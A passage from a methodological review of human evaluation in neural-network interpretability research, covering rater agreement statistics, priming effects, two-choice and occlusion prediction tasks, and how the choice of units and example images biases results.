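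They also defend the ratings, arguing that the statistics are low because experts were stricter than beginners (3.76 against 4.17), not because evaluators disagreed at random. If one rater always scores a point lower than another, the intraclass correlation drops even though they rank everything the same way. But the gap between the groups is only about 0.4 of a point, while pairs of evaluators were two or more points apart over a fifth of the time. Individual evaluators may differ in strictness more than the groups do, so strictness could explain part of the disagreement, but probably not most of it.

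The paper also cites Kendall's W to support its ratings. W measures how closely raters agree on an order, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement. It was 0.260 for the face network and 0.083 for the classifier, so agreement was low here too. W was also calculated on the order of the seven qualities, for example whether the answers were better organized than they were useful, so it doesn't show that raters agreed on which answers were better.

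Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, got a very different result. They study SAE latents in a language model and describe each one by what activates it and what the model becomes more likely to write when the latent is turned up. One latent responds to tourism and promotes "Malibu", "Kauai" and "Puglia". A language-model agent writes an interpretation that links the input to the output, in this case that tourism brings up specific destinations.

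Two researchers with experience of SAEs rated the plausibility of these interpretations for 40 latents. Neither could see the system's own scores or the other's ratings. Their weighted kappa was 0.841, and their ratings were within one point of each other 92.5% of the time. When Liu and colleagues reduced the ratings to pass or fail, with 4 as the pass mark, the researchers agreed on 92.5% of the latents. The kappa for pass or fail was 0.826, which implies chance agreement of about 57%, so the high percentage was not just due to both researchers passing nearly everything.

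The two specialists mostly agreed on how convincing an interpretation was, but they agreed less on what kind of link it described. They could decide that both ends of the link expressed the same concept, that they expressed different but related concepts, or that the evidence supported no connection. They chose the same label for 70% of the latents, with a kappa of 0.576.

### Why the results differ

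Expertise could explain the difference, since two researchers from the same small field have read the same papers and have probably looked at hundreds of latents, whereas Chouman and colleagues mixed beginners with experts. But their paper does not show that the experts agreed with one another any better than the beginners did, and on the classifier the experts' ratings were more spread out.

The choice of items probably matters at least as much. Liu and colleagues picked latents with low, middle and high scores, so raters had clear failures and clear successes to agree on. Chouman and colleagues collected all their answers from one system, and those answers may have been about equally good. If so, even careful evaluators would get an alpha near zero, because there were no real differences to find.

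The two raters from the worked example show how large this effect can be. If they also rated 100 grids of randomly picked photographs, and each called 10 of these coherent independently of the other, they would agree on 166 of the 200 grids, or 83%, which is slightly less than before. But each would have called exactly half the grids coherent, so chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.66, up from 0.11 on the original grids. Kappa would rise because the raters can tell real grids from random ones, even though they are no better at telling one real grid from another.

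The raters were also asked different questions. Most people would give the same answer to a narrow question like whether tourism plausibly leads to Malibu, but whether an explanation is useful or trustworthy depends on what the reader wants from it. A kappa from one pair of people and 40 items is also not very precise, because another pair might have agreed less. Separating these possible reasons for the difference in agreement would require giving both kinds of rater the same items and questions.

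Averaging over more people helps with noisy ratings, up to a point. If one rater's intraclass correlation is ρ, the average of k raters has a reliability of

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.066, nine raters reach about 0.39, close to the 0.377 that Chouman and colleagues report. Three raters per item, which is common in studies of neurons, would reach only 0.17. Reaching 0.75 would take more than forty raters.

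### Raters can agree and be wrong

Kappa and alpha compare raters only with one another, and neither formula refers to the network. Raters can therefore agree perfectly while all making the same error.

This matters because people share habits of looking. Nearly everyone who sees a dog on a lawn says "dog", so a hundred raters can call a unit that responds to grass a dog detector with a kappa of 1. Singla and colleagues found a sign of this when they compared workers' descriptions of the same unit. The descriptions were more alike when the pictures contained few, prominent objects. If a unit responds to a faint texture, clutter in its top photographs will lower agreement among raters without making the unit any less regular.

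Low agreement between raters is more informative than high agreement because it limits how strongly their scores can correlate with anything else. By a standard result in test theory, that limit is the square root of the score's reliability. For a single rater with a reliability of 0.066, it is about 0.26, so one person's score can't be a good guide to the network. A kappa of 0.84 rules out this problem but doesn't show that the ratings are a good guide.

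### A label before the rating

Priming means that something a person saw or read beforehand shifts their answer. The clearest example in this field is a name printed next to the photographs. A rater who reads "grass" will look for grass and find some in most outdoor pictures. In *CLIP-Dissect*, even names drawn at random from a word list scored higher than expected, which could be due to priming or careless clicking. All the raters in that study saw a name, so we can't tell how they would have judged the same pictures without one.

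Research on persuasion gives some idea of how easily people accept an empty explanation. The psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues had a researcher ask to go first at a library's copy machine. When the request was small, 60% of people agreed if the researcher gave no reason and 94% if the researcher claimed to be in a rush. When the researcher said "because I have to make copies", which doesn't explain the need to go first, 93% agreed.

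Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried the same idea on a nutrition app. Thirty people, split into three groups of ten, used a mock-up to plan meals for their mother. One group got no explanations, one got real ones, and one got placebos such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." Afterwards, two of the ten people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine of the ten who got placebos and all ten who got real explanations.

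The participants also said whether they felt they had understood how the app processed the data. Eight people in the placebo group agreed, as did six in the group that got real explanations. The placebos seem to have affected choices as well. The app recommended a salad for lunch although the mother disliked salad. Nobody without explanations chose it, but four people did in each of the other groups. With ten people per group, these results are only suggestive, and Eiband and colleagues don't test their significance. Still, asking raters how easy a unit was to interpret, as rating studies do, measures something close to this feeling of having understood.

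Empty explanations don't always sway people. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues gave people an AI's prediction and had them judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Some participants also saw explanations that sounded plausible but did not reflect how the AI worked. The participants tended to follow their own intuition.

### Pictures that look scientific

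A grid with coloured heatmaps might make people more generous just because it looks scientific, but the best-known evidence for such an effect comes from studies of brain images and has not held up well. *Empirical neuroenchantment* recounts that McCabe and Castel found people saw more scientific merit in research on the mind when it came with colourful brain images than when it came with bar graphs or plain text. According to *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction*, two reviews and several other studies failed to replicate this finding.

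A related effect of words has more support. Weisberg and colleagues gave people good and bad explanations of psychological phenomena, with or without a sentence of irrelevant neuroscience. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* describes the bad explanations as restatements of the finding. People found these more satisfying when they contained neuroscience, but it did not make the good explanations more satisfying. *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom* reports that neuroscience students showed the same effect, and that neither the explanation's length nor its jargon accounted for it. If something similar holds for units, a scientific-looking display would raise the ratings of incoherent grids more than those of coherent ones, making the two harder to tell apart.

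In *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, Scurich and Shniderman (2014) wrote that attempts to replicate both effects had largely failed, and proposed that people find neuroscience persuasive when they like the conclusion. In two experiments, participants read a newspaper article about an invented study. They judged the study sound when its result fitted their existing beliefs, and found fault with the same study when it didn't.

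This is a reason for caution when researchers rate their own units. Researchers who have spent a year on a method for finding interpretable latents want the latents to be interpretable, and that hope can raise their coherence ratings because there is no right answer to check them against. Paulo and Belrose were also their own raters, but their task had a right answer that they didn't know, so hoping for a high score could not raise it.

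Experience doesn't seem to be enough of a safeguard either. Kaur and colleagues (2024), summarizing several earlier studies, write that both machine learning practitioners and lay users misuse interpretability tools and trust them too much.

### The task changes the rating

People's opinions of the same material depend on what they are doing with it, even without a label or a fancy display. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed online workers 24 plates of food, with a simulated AI that judged whether each plate's fat content was above a certain level. The AI explained its judgments either by showing four plates it classed as similar, rather like a grid of top-activating examples, or by listing the ingredients it had recognized.

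In the first experiment, 183 workers predicted what the AI would decide. Afterwards, 62% said they preferred the AI with the example plates. In the second experiment, workers judged the fat content themselves with the AI's help, and 63% of those who saw explanations preferred the ingredient lists. Workers also trusted the AI with example plates more in the first experiment, but the one with ingredient lists more in the second. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

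Workers' preferences were also a poor guide to which explanations helped them. When the AI was wrong, workers in the second experiment still answered correctly 63% of the time with example plates, but only 48% of the time with the ingredient lists that most of them preferred. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that effort explains this. People who have to study explanations like easy ones, while people who can ignore them may take a demanding one as a sign of competence.

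A third, smaller study gives some support to this. Eleven people did the second task in a laboratory while thinking aloud, and eight of them preferred the example plates, as the workers in the first experiment had. Talking about the explanations may have made them pay closer attention. If so, asking raters to explain their ratings can change the ratings. But these participants were mostly graduate students, so other differences could explain the result.

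Explanations can also distort people's view of the system being explained. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) had people use an image classifier and then estimate its accuracy. People who saw explanations that made little sense to them underestimated the classifier's accuracy, even though they had watched it work. Raters could give a strange-looking unit a low rating because of the same reaction.

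### Heatmaps and practice trials

A heatmap shows the rater where to look, which is often useful. Singla and colleagues show a unit whose top photographs all contain sky, water and ground, so a rater could not tell from the photographs alone which of these matters. The heatmaps mark the ground. In another case, the heatmaps did not help because they marked a monkey's body in one picture, its tail in the next and its face in a third.

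But heatmaps also make any unit look more definite than it is. Singla and colleagues take the unit's activation at each position in the photograph, rescale the values to run from 0 to 1, and enlarge the result to the photograph's size. The rescaling puts the strongest spot at full brightness even if the unit barely responded. Workers shown nine photographs therefore see a bright spot in each, which suggests that each contains something to find. All the workers saw the heatmaps, so the study can't show how much of their agreement is due to the highlighting.

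The display did influence some workers' descriptions. Workers also saw photographs that Singla and colleagues had altered to raise the activation, which gave them odd colours and patterns. For a unit linked to white sharks, one worker wrote "Psychedelic colors". Others wrote "rainbow hued circle" for a unit linked to poles and "video game" for one linked to hermit crabs. These descriptions very likely came from the altered pictures. The workers accurately described what was on the screen, but the visualization method had partly created what they saw.

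Practice trials influence raters more subtly. Raters need them to learn the task, but if the practice grids all show objects and raters are praised for answers like "dogs" and "wheels", they learn that the researchers want objects. They will then agree more with one another and may stop mentioning textures and colours. This kind of bad training lowers scores in a prediction task, where answers are checked against the network's responses, but in a rating study it just looks like better agreement.

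### An experiment on label priming

Measuring the effect of a label directly would be fairly simple. A study could use a few hundred grids of top-activating photographs and a hundred grids of randomly chosen ones. Each grid would have four versions: one without a name, one with the best available name, one with a plausible wrong name (such as "grass" for dogs on lawns), and one with a random word. Each worker would see a grid in only one version, assigned at random, and rate from 1 to 5 how well the photographs belong together. The question would have to be the same in all four versions and could not mention the name.

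The priming effect is the difference between the average ratings of the same grids with and without a name. A rise on the random grids would show that the name biased the raters, because those grids have no theme to notice. On the real grids, a rise could also come from a good name helping people notice a theme that is there. Workers could then pick the photographs that belong to the theme from a new batch. If those who had read "grass" chose empty lawns and the rest chose dogs, the name would have changed which theme people saw as well as how generously they scored it.

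The experiment would be cheap. If ratings have a standard deviation of one point, detecting a shift of 0.2 points by the usual statistical standards takes about 400 independent ratings per version. At eight cents per response, the rate in one of the neuron studies, all four versions would cost about $130. The actual cost would be somewhat higher because ratings by the same worker are not independent, so more of them would be needed.

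### Remedies

Blinding means withholding information that could sway raters, as Liu and colleagues did. A study that compares two methods should also hide which method each unit came from and shuffle the units together, especially if the raters invented one of the methods. Blinding doesn't remove what raters already believe about units in general, so it works better for comparisons than for absolute scores.

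Another remedy is to have raters write down their own name for the theme before they see the proposed one. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which people made the best decisions when they had to commit to a preliminary answer before seeing the system's recommendation. For units, the raters' own names also provide evidence on the second of the five claims, that people name the theme alike. A drawback is that someone who has just come up with "things with handles" may be reluctant to admit that the photographs have nothing in common. To check for this, half of the raters could rate coherence before naming the theme.

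Researchers can test the effect of heatmaps by giving some raters the heatmaps of a different unit. If these raters agree as much as those given the correct heatmaps, the bright spots were producing the agreement.

Mixing random grids in with the real ones gives a practical baseline for the ratings, as the random names did in *CLIP-Dissect*. But researchers should calculate kappa or alpha separately for the real grids, because the random ones can raise it substantially, as in the example with 200 grids.

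Buçinca and colleagues screened workers with a catch trial, a question with an obvious answer ("What color is the sky?"), and excluded 17 of 200 workers in one experiment and 11 of 113 in the other. This removes bots and people who click through without reading, but not people who are too easily satisfied. In the first experiment, the remaining workers also judged, for every plate, whether the AI had used appropriate examples or ingredients. When it had not, about half of their answers were still yes.

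A grid of nine unrelated photographs is a harder catch trial and closer to the actual task. But researchers shouldn't use the same random grids both to screen raters and to set the scale's baseline. If they exclude everyone who sees a theme in those grids, the remaining answers will set the baseline too low, and every real unit will look more coherent than it should.

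## Experiments in which people predict what activates a unit

Rating studies need blinding, catch trials and random grids largely because rating questions have no wrong answers. A prediction task avoids this problem because the network's activations determine which of two new pictures is the right choice.

### The two-choice task

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, developed the standard version to find out whether feature visualizations help people at all. They used InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, which is the image classifier that Olah and colleagues examine in *Zoom In*. The units were channels, and a channel's activation was its average over the whole picture. Each trial went as follows:

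1. The right side of the screen shows nine reference images that activate the unit very strongly, and the left side shows nine that activate it very weakly.
2. Two new photographs, the query images, appear in the middle. One comes from the top of the unit's activation range and the other from the bottom.
3. The participant clicks on the photograph that seems to belong with the images on the right, and the same click records a confidence from 1 to 3.
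4. The screen shows which photograph was correct.

Suppose the images on the right include a zebra, a deckchair and a barcode, and the query images are a tiger and a bowl of soup. A participant who has noticed the stripes will pick the tiger. A participant who thinks the unit responds to animals will also pick the tiger, but will wrongly choose a seal over a striped awning.

Participants can't raise their scores in this task by being generous or by answering as everyone else would. Guessing between the two pictures gives a known baseline of 50% accuracy. Applied to two items, the formula for intrusion scores gives s = 2 × accuracy − 1, where s is the share of trials in which people know the answer. An accuracy of 80% therefore means that they knew it in 60% of trials.

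In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with feature visualizations as references and 92% of the time with photographs. By the formula, they knew the answer in 64% and 84% of trials. Without references, they chose correctly about 50% of the time. Participants were also more confident with photographs, and their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster than with visualizations. Borowski and colleagues had included photographs only as a baseline and did not expect them to help more than visualizations.

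A second experiment with 23 people gave the same ranking, with 91% accuracy for photographs and 72% for feature visualizations. The visualization score was ten points lower than in the first experiment, although the display was the same, which shows how much results from small groups can vary. Accuracy was lower when participants saw only one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, at 73% with a photograph and about 65% with a visualization.

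One objection is that the query images were also photographs, so participants who saw photographs as references only had to match photographs with photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that researchers mainly want to know how a unit behaves on natural pictures. That is a good reason to use photographs to predict this behavior, but it doesn't show that feature visualizations misrepresent the unit. A visualization could isolate exactly what the unit responds to, and people might still struggle to recognize it in a street scene.

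In the second experiment, Borowski and colleagues found no significant difference in performance between participants who knew convolutional networks well and those who did not (p = 0.44). With 23 participants, they could easily have missed a moderate difference. Still, the result encouraged later teams to recruit lay participants online, which made much larger studies possible. Participants in the second experiment also did about equally well on randomly chosen units and on units hand-picked for being interpretable.

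Participants rated how intuitive they found the feature visualizations of three units. The ratings varied widely and were neutral on average, and they rose significantly after the experiment for only one of the three units. Some participants found the visualizations exhausting, and four said their first gut feeling was more reliable than careful thought. Borowski and colleagues looked through the trials themselves and were often surprised that participants had found the right answer.

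So people can predict a unit's response from pictures they find neither intuitive nor easy to explain. A rating study of the same visualizations would probably have produced a mediocre score without showing that people could make these predictions.

### Covering part of a picture

A participant can do well in the two-choice task without knowing what in the pictures activates the unit. For instance, they might look for dogs when the unit responds to the grass the dogs stand on. To predict how the activation changes when someone edits the picture, a participant has to know whether the unit responds to the dogs or the grass.

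Largely the same team tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, again with InceptionV1. The researchers took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and covered part of it with a square of 90 by 90 pixels, filled with the average colour of the area it hid. They tried the square in every position and kept the two versions with the lowest and highest activation. Participants saw both and were asked which one activated the unit more. The researchers did not assume any knowledge of machine learning, so the instructions described a machine that "favored" some images over others.

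The experiment compared five groups of 50 online workers. Four groups each saw a different kind of reference image: feature visualizations, photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except the patch that mattered most to the unit. The fifth group saw no references and had to decide from the two covered pictures alone.

Workers were right 60% of the time without references and 66% to 68% of the time with any kind of reference. By the formula, people knew the answer in about 20% of trials without references and about 34% with them, so the references made the difference in roughly one trial in seven. Feature visualizations had no significant advantage over photographs here, although their supposed strength is that everything in them contributes to the activation.

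How did people without any information about the unit get 60%? The researchers worked out how well four simple strategies would do, none of which uses the reference images:

- **Centre.** Choose the version where the square is further from the middle, because photographers tend to put important things there.
- **Main object.** Choose the version where the square hides less of the most prominent object. Three of the researchers judged this by hand, and a random choice decided the third of the trials in which they were very unsure.
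- **Contrast.** Choose the version where the square hides the plainer area, such as a patch of blue sky.
- **Saliency.** Choose the version where the square hides the area that people are less likely to look at, according to a model of human eye movements.

The main-object and contrast strategies did best, with 63% each. A person who followed either one and ignored the references would have scored within about five points of the people who studied the references. Most of the success above 50% therefore requires no knowledge of the particular unit, only the knowledge that classifiers tend to respond to the interesting parts of photographs.

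Participants' individual choices also resembled these strategies, the saliency strategy most and the centre strategy least. However, no average kappa, either between participants or between participants and a strategy, was above 0.40. People seem to have relied partly on what caught their eye and partly on their own judgment. The paper points out that agreement with the saliency strategy is also a good sign about the classifier, which has apparently learned to use the parts of a picture that people look at.

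The low scores may partly reflect the design of the task rather than a failure to understand the units. A square of fixed size may cover only half of what activates a unit, or may also cover much that is irrelevant. In some trials the two versions produced nearly the same activation, and accuracy tended to rise as the difference grew. Participants found some units easy, including one that seemed to respond to yellow and black.

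However, the two lead researchers took the test themselves and scored only one to six points higher than the online workers, so inattention is an unlikely explanation. The blurred photographs removed most of the doubt about which part of each reference image mattered, but accuracy stayed the same. Either people could not work out what the clear patches had in common, or they could not tell which square hid more of it.

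### Larger networks and less extreme pictures

In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues reused the original two-choice task to compare nine networks. They hoped larger networks would be easier to interpret, for two reasons. A larger network has more units, so it might not need to represent several unrelated features with the same unit. Networks trained on more data also tend to make decisions more like people's, which could mean they rely on things people recognize.

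The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to one with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. More than 1,900 online workers gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units, and about 76,000 responses passed the quality checks. The question on the screen was "Which image at the center matches the Right References better?"

With photographs as references, accuracy was around 80% for every network and did not rise with the size of the network or its training data. The newest designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old at the time. Photographs again worked better than feature visualizations for every network on which the team tested both. Confident answers were more often correct for almost all networks with photographs, but for two at most with visualizations.

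Zimmermann and colleagues chose enough units to detect a difference of ten percentage points between two networks, which they considered the smallest difference of practical importance. The study could therefore have missed a smaller gain from scale, such as three points. But even that gain would have been disappointing, given how greatly the networks differed in size and training data.

Individual units differed much more than networks did in how easily people could predict what activates them. Zimmermann and colleagues tried to predict which units people would find easy from how concentrated a unit's activation was in one part of the picture and from how rarely the unit responded, but neither measure helped much.

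The 80% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds because the query images were extreme. For each unit, the researchers took the reference images from the 180 photographs that activated it most, and the strong query images from the next 20. ImageNet's training set has about 1.28 million photographs, so the strong query images were all in the top 0.016%. The weak query images came from the photographs that activated the unit least.

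They then repeated the experiment on two of the networks with less extreme query images and the same kind of references. The table shows the position of the strong query image in each version, with the number of photographs calculated from the size of ImageNet.

| Difficulty | Strong query image | Photographs that activate the unit more |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Just below the references | About 180 to 200 |
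| Medium | 99th percentile | About 13,000 |
| Hard | 95th percentile | About 64,000 |
| Very hard | 85th percentile | About 190,000 |

When the references were photographs, accuracy dropped sharply from about 80% when the query images came from the 99th percentile, even though these images still activate the unit more strongly than 99% of others do. It fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. When the references were feature visualizations, accuracy on less extreme query images fell close to 50%, little better than guessing.

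Nearly every unit became harder to predict, but some much more than others. People's accuracy on a unit in the easy version was a poor predictor of how far it would fall. A unit with an excellent score on extreme pictures can therefore be a poor choice for someone who needs to know how it behaves more generally. Because of an oversight, only 63 of the 80 units were the same at every difficulty level, but the researchers found the same pattern in those 63 alone.

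The harder version could be unfair if a unit responds very strongly to cats and somewhat less strongly to cars. The references would all show cats, so a participant could not know that a photograph of a car was the right answer. Zimmermann and colleagues checked for this by looking at how the activations were distributed. If cats and cars produced separate groups of activations, the distribution should have several peaks. They found a single peak that thinned out smoothly towards the top, and concluded that the harder query images probably reflected the same kind of behaviour in the unit as the references.

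This argument has two weaknesses. Activations for cats and for cars could each spread over a wide range and overlap, which would also produce a single smooth peak. The published distributions also cover only 15 units from GoogLeNet, whereas the harder versions of the task used two other networks. If the references leave out a second thing that the unit responds to, people who see only the strongest examples get an incomplete idea of the unit. The drop in accuracy is then a fair measure of how incomplete that idea is, even though the participants did nothing wrong.

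### Solving the task by object category

Participants can also get trials right without recognizing what the unit responds to. For example, if a unit responds to fish scales, the photographs that activate it most will nearly all show fish, and those that activate it least may well all show dogs. When the query images are a fish and a dog, anyone can sort them correctly without noticing the scales.

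*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) identified this shortcut in the standard task. In one example, participants can use the weakly activating reference images to rule out the monkey, which is easier than seeing what the strongly activating photographs share. Three participants in Borowski and colleagues' earlier study said that the weakly activating images were important to their decisions.

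To block the shortcut, Colin and colleagues matched the two sets of references by category. They looked up the ImageNet labels of the nine strongly activating photographs, then searched the 400 photographs that activated the unit least for nine with the same labels. If there weren't enough, they moved up a step in WordNet, a database that arranges words from specific to general, so a terrier could stand in for a spaniel because both are dogs. They allowed up to four steps and matched all but one unit. For the fish-scale unit, the weak references might now be fish photographed with their scales hidden, so a participant would have to look for something other than "fish".

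Colin and colleagues used the control in a larger comparison of neurons and directions in two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. Earlier prediction studies had tested single channels, which often respond to several unrelated things, so a low score might mean only that channels are the wrong parts of a network to test. The team recruited 481 people for three experiments, and each person saw either neurons or directions.

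Each neuron had a matching direction. To find it, the researchers took the 300 photographs that activated the neuron most and recorded the activations of the whole layer. This gives a table A with a row for each photograph and a column for each neuron in the layer. A method called non-negative matrix factorization then approximates the table as a product of two smaller ones:

A ≈ Z Dᵀ, where no entry of Z or D is negative

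The table D contains ten directions, and Z records how much of each direction every photograph contains. Because no entry is negative, the method builds each photograph's activations by adding directions and can't use one to cancel another. The researchers kept the direction that was strongest in the most photographs, out of 300. If a neuron responded to 200 photographs of cats and 100 of cars, the direction they kept would ideally be one for cats.

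| Network | References matched by category | Accuracy, neurons | Accuracy, directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | No | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50 | Yes | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16 | Yes | 77.1% | 81.5% |

In all three experiments, people predicted what activates a direction better than what activates a neuron, and the differences were statistically significant. Directions became easier to predict in deeper layers, while there was no reliable trend for neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports a similar advantage in AlexNet for principal components, which are the directions along which a layer's activations vary most.

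If people had mostly been using the shortcut, blocking it should have lowered their scores a good deal. The score for neurons fell by less than three points and the score for directions rose slightly. Both changes were about as large as one would expect from testing different people. The shortcut may never have been very important, or the control may not have fully blocked it. Colin and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. They looked through the trials by hand and judged the control only partly successful. After four steps up from "terrier", almost any animal might count as a match.

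The advantage for directions may come partly from how Colin and colleagues found them. Their method sorted the photographs that most strongly activated a neuron into ten overlapping patterns, and they kept the most common one. Photographs picked this way are likely to look alike, as O'Mahony and colleagues' did after an algorithm separated a neuron's photographs of peacocks from its photographs of vans. Colin and colleagues also ranked each direction only on the photographs that activated its neuron most or least. They say that future studies should test directions learned from a whole layer's activations. However, a check of how sensitive the networks' outputs were to each unit suggested that the directions mattered at least as much as the neurons.

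The choice between neurons and directions also affected the comparison of the two networks. With neurons, ResNet50 and VGG16 were about equally easy to predict. With directions, ResNet50 was easier, at 85.1% against 81.5%. Colin and colleagues think this is because ResNet50 spreads its patterns over more neurons. They measured the spread of each direction d in a layer of p neurons with

(√p − ‖d‖₁ / ‖d‖₂) / (√p − 1)

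where ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the direction's weights and ‖d‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The result is 1 if all the weight is on one neuron and 0 if every neuron has the same weight. The average was 0.40 for ResNet50 and 0.45 for VGG16, so ResNet50's directions were indeed a little more spread out.

They conclude that earlier comparisons based on single neurons, including the comparison of nine networks, may have been misleading. This is a reasonable concern, because a larger network could be easier to understand in ways that tests of individual channels miss. But two networks are too few to show whether larger ones are easier to interpret when researchers test directions.

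### Clicking on the feature

Showing only one query image prevents people from sorting by category more thoroughly. In *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) asked people to predict where in a new picture a unit would be active. The units were SAE latents from vision transformers, a newer type of network that divides a picture into small patches. Participants saw a feature visualization and nine photographs that strongly activated the latent, with heatmaps showing where it was active in each. They then clicked where they expected to find the same thing in the new picture.

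The researchers scored each click using the new picture's heatmap, which participants didn't see. They ranked the heatmap's value at the clicked spot against all the other values in the picture. A click on a spot with a value in the middle of this ranking scores 50%, and clicks on more active spots score higher. A score of 80% is therefore not comparable to 80% in the two-choice task, which is the share of correct answers.

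The study had 119 participants and compared three networks. Two, DINOv2 and DINOv3, were trained on unlabeled pictures. The third was DINOv2 trained further to match people's judgments of which pictures look alike. The median scores were 71.2% for DINOv2, 78.1% for DINOv3 and 86.8% for the version with the extra training. Only the last differed significantly from the others. The third network's latents tended to respond to smaller, more clearly bounded parts of a picture, but it was seven percentage points less accurate at classifying ImageNet photographs.

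*Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, a follow-up by Colin, Oliver and Serre with 228 participants and six networks, reports scores from 71% to 86%. A network trained on labelled pictures scored highest. This time, a network's agreement with people about fine visual similarity did not predict its score. That may be because the six networks had similar levels of agreement (83.5% to 87.8%). The specially trained network in the first study reached 95.5%.

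Agreement about broad categories correlated with higher scores (r = 0.84). But this could easily be a coincidence, because the correlation comes from only six networks and is the only one of the three the researchers tested with a p-value below 0.05 (p = 0.04).

The clicking task removes the choice between a fish and a dog, but it may allow another shortcut. For each picture, the researchers chose the three latents that mattered most to the network's classification. These latents are probably active on the main object, so a participant who always clicked on that object might score well above 50% without learning anything about the latent. People with no references beat chance in the occlusion study for a similar reason. The clicking task's 50% level is calculated from the heatmap, and a better baseline would be the clicks of people who had seen only the new picture.

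People also knew that the feature was somewhere in the picture. Their clicks therefore can't reveal whether they would have noticed its absence.

### Strong responses and ordinary ones

Success in the two-choice task supports the third of the five claims, prediction of activation, for pictures at the two ends of a unit's range. It is also better evidence for the first claim than a high coherence rating is, because people who saw no real pattern in the references would have had to guess. The evidence is less direct when participants answered by ruling out the picture that resembled the weak references.

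These experiments don't test the second claim, that people give the theme the same name, because participants didn't have to name anything. They can even succeed without a concept, by comparing the colours and shapes in the query images with those in the references. In *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) used an automatic measure of image similarity to produce scores that correlate at 0.80 with people's scores.

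The occlusion task addresses the fourth claim, about the effect of changing the input, and people did only slightly better on it with references than without. None of the tasks tests the fifth claim. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, 2026) points out that explaining how inputs activate a neuron is different from explaining how that activation affects the model's output, and that the second kind of explanation needs other evaluation methods.

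Even the third claim remains mostly open for ordinary pictures. Imagine a unit that responds most strongly to bell towers, which appear in one photograph out of a hundred, and a participant who recognizes every one of them. If the strong query image always has a bell tower and the weak one never does, the participant will score 100%. Now take two photographs at random. In about 98% of such pairs, either neither photograph has a bell tower or both do, so the participant has to guess. The expected accuracy is

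0.02 × 100% + 0.98 × 50% = 51%

The participant has the same correct knowledge in both tests, but it doesn't cover what makes the unit respond slightly more to one photograph without a bell tower than to another. That could be vertical lines, grey stone or many small influences combined.

It is reasonable to argue that these small differences don't matter for units that are silent most of the time, as SAE latents usually are. A description of such a unit can be useful even if it doesn't predict which of two inputs without the described feature produces the higher activation. The argument is less convincing for the channels in the two-choice studies. The distributions that Zimmermann and colleagues published have no gap between "on" and "off", so the activations provide no clear threshold for separating the described feature from the background. Later layers receive the middling activations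 along with the high ones, and may well use them.

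## How the choice of units and examples changes the verdict

Before anyone rates or predicts anything, researchers choose which units to show and which inputs represent each unit, and either choice can make an ordinary network look impressive. The two-choice experiments mostly drew their units at random but took their pictures from the two ends of each unit's range.

### How many striking units a large network yields

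An image classifier could have 20,000 units, none of which responds to anything a person would recognize. In a grid of the nine photographs that most activate a unit, the photographs will still sometimes look alike by chance. If this happens for 2% of the units, the network has 20,000 × 0.02 = 400 coherent grids. A researcher who needs twelve for a figure can pick the best 3% of them.

If the researcher draws twelve units at random instead, an average of 0.24 will look coherent by accident, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22%. Twelve coherent grids out of twelve would therefore be overwhelming evidence against an accident. But a figure showing twelve units selected from a larger set could contain the same grids, so readers can't judge either figure without knowing how many units the researcher looked through.

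Testing with a second batch of photographs helps, because a fluke in one batch shouldn't repeat in the next. If flukes are independent across batches, this test would identify about 392 of the 400. It wouldn't identify units whose examples look alike for a systematic reason that has little to do with the unit.

### Hand-picked and random units

In practice, hand-picking may matter less than this arithmetic suggests. Borowski and colleagues tested this in their first experiment, in which ten people who knew convolutional networks predicted the activations of 45 channels. The researchers drew 36 at random from all parts of the network and picked the other nine for being easy to interpret, mostly from an overview in the appendix to *Feature Visualization*.

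Participants did slightly better on the hand-picked channels, but the difference was not significant with either photographs (p = 0.59) or feature visualizations (p = 0.18) as references. Borowski and colleagues concluded that unrepresentative examples are a minor concern.

The sample was small, though, with 90 answers for each kind of reference image (ten people and nine channels) against 360 for the random channels. At an accuracy of about 82%, the difference between groups of these sizes has a standard error of roughly 4.5 percentage points, so the experiment would usually not have detected a true advantage of five or six points. Overall accuracy with photographs was already 92%, which also left little room for improvement.

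The pictures were also extreme. The strong query image always came from the 110 photographs, out of 50,000, that activated the channel most, and the weak one from the 20 that activated it least. A channel that responds to one thing and a channel that responds to many unrelated things may both be easy to predict at these extremes but differ a great deal in between. Zimmermann and colleagues did use less extreme pictures, but didn't compare hand-picked units with random ones.

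The result also raises doubts about picking units by eye, because channels that look interpretable to researchers may be no easier to predict than random ones. On average, participants rated the three visualizations from the same published overview as neither intuitive nor unintuitive, although Borowski and colleagues had chosen them to give the method its best chance of a high rating.

### One neuron with three meanings

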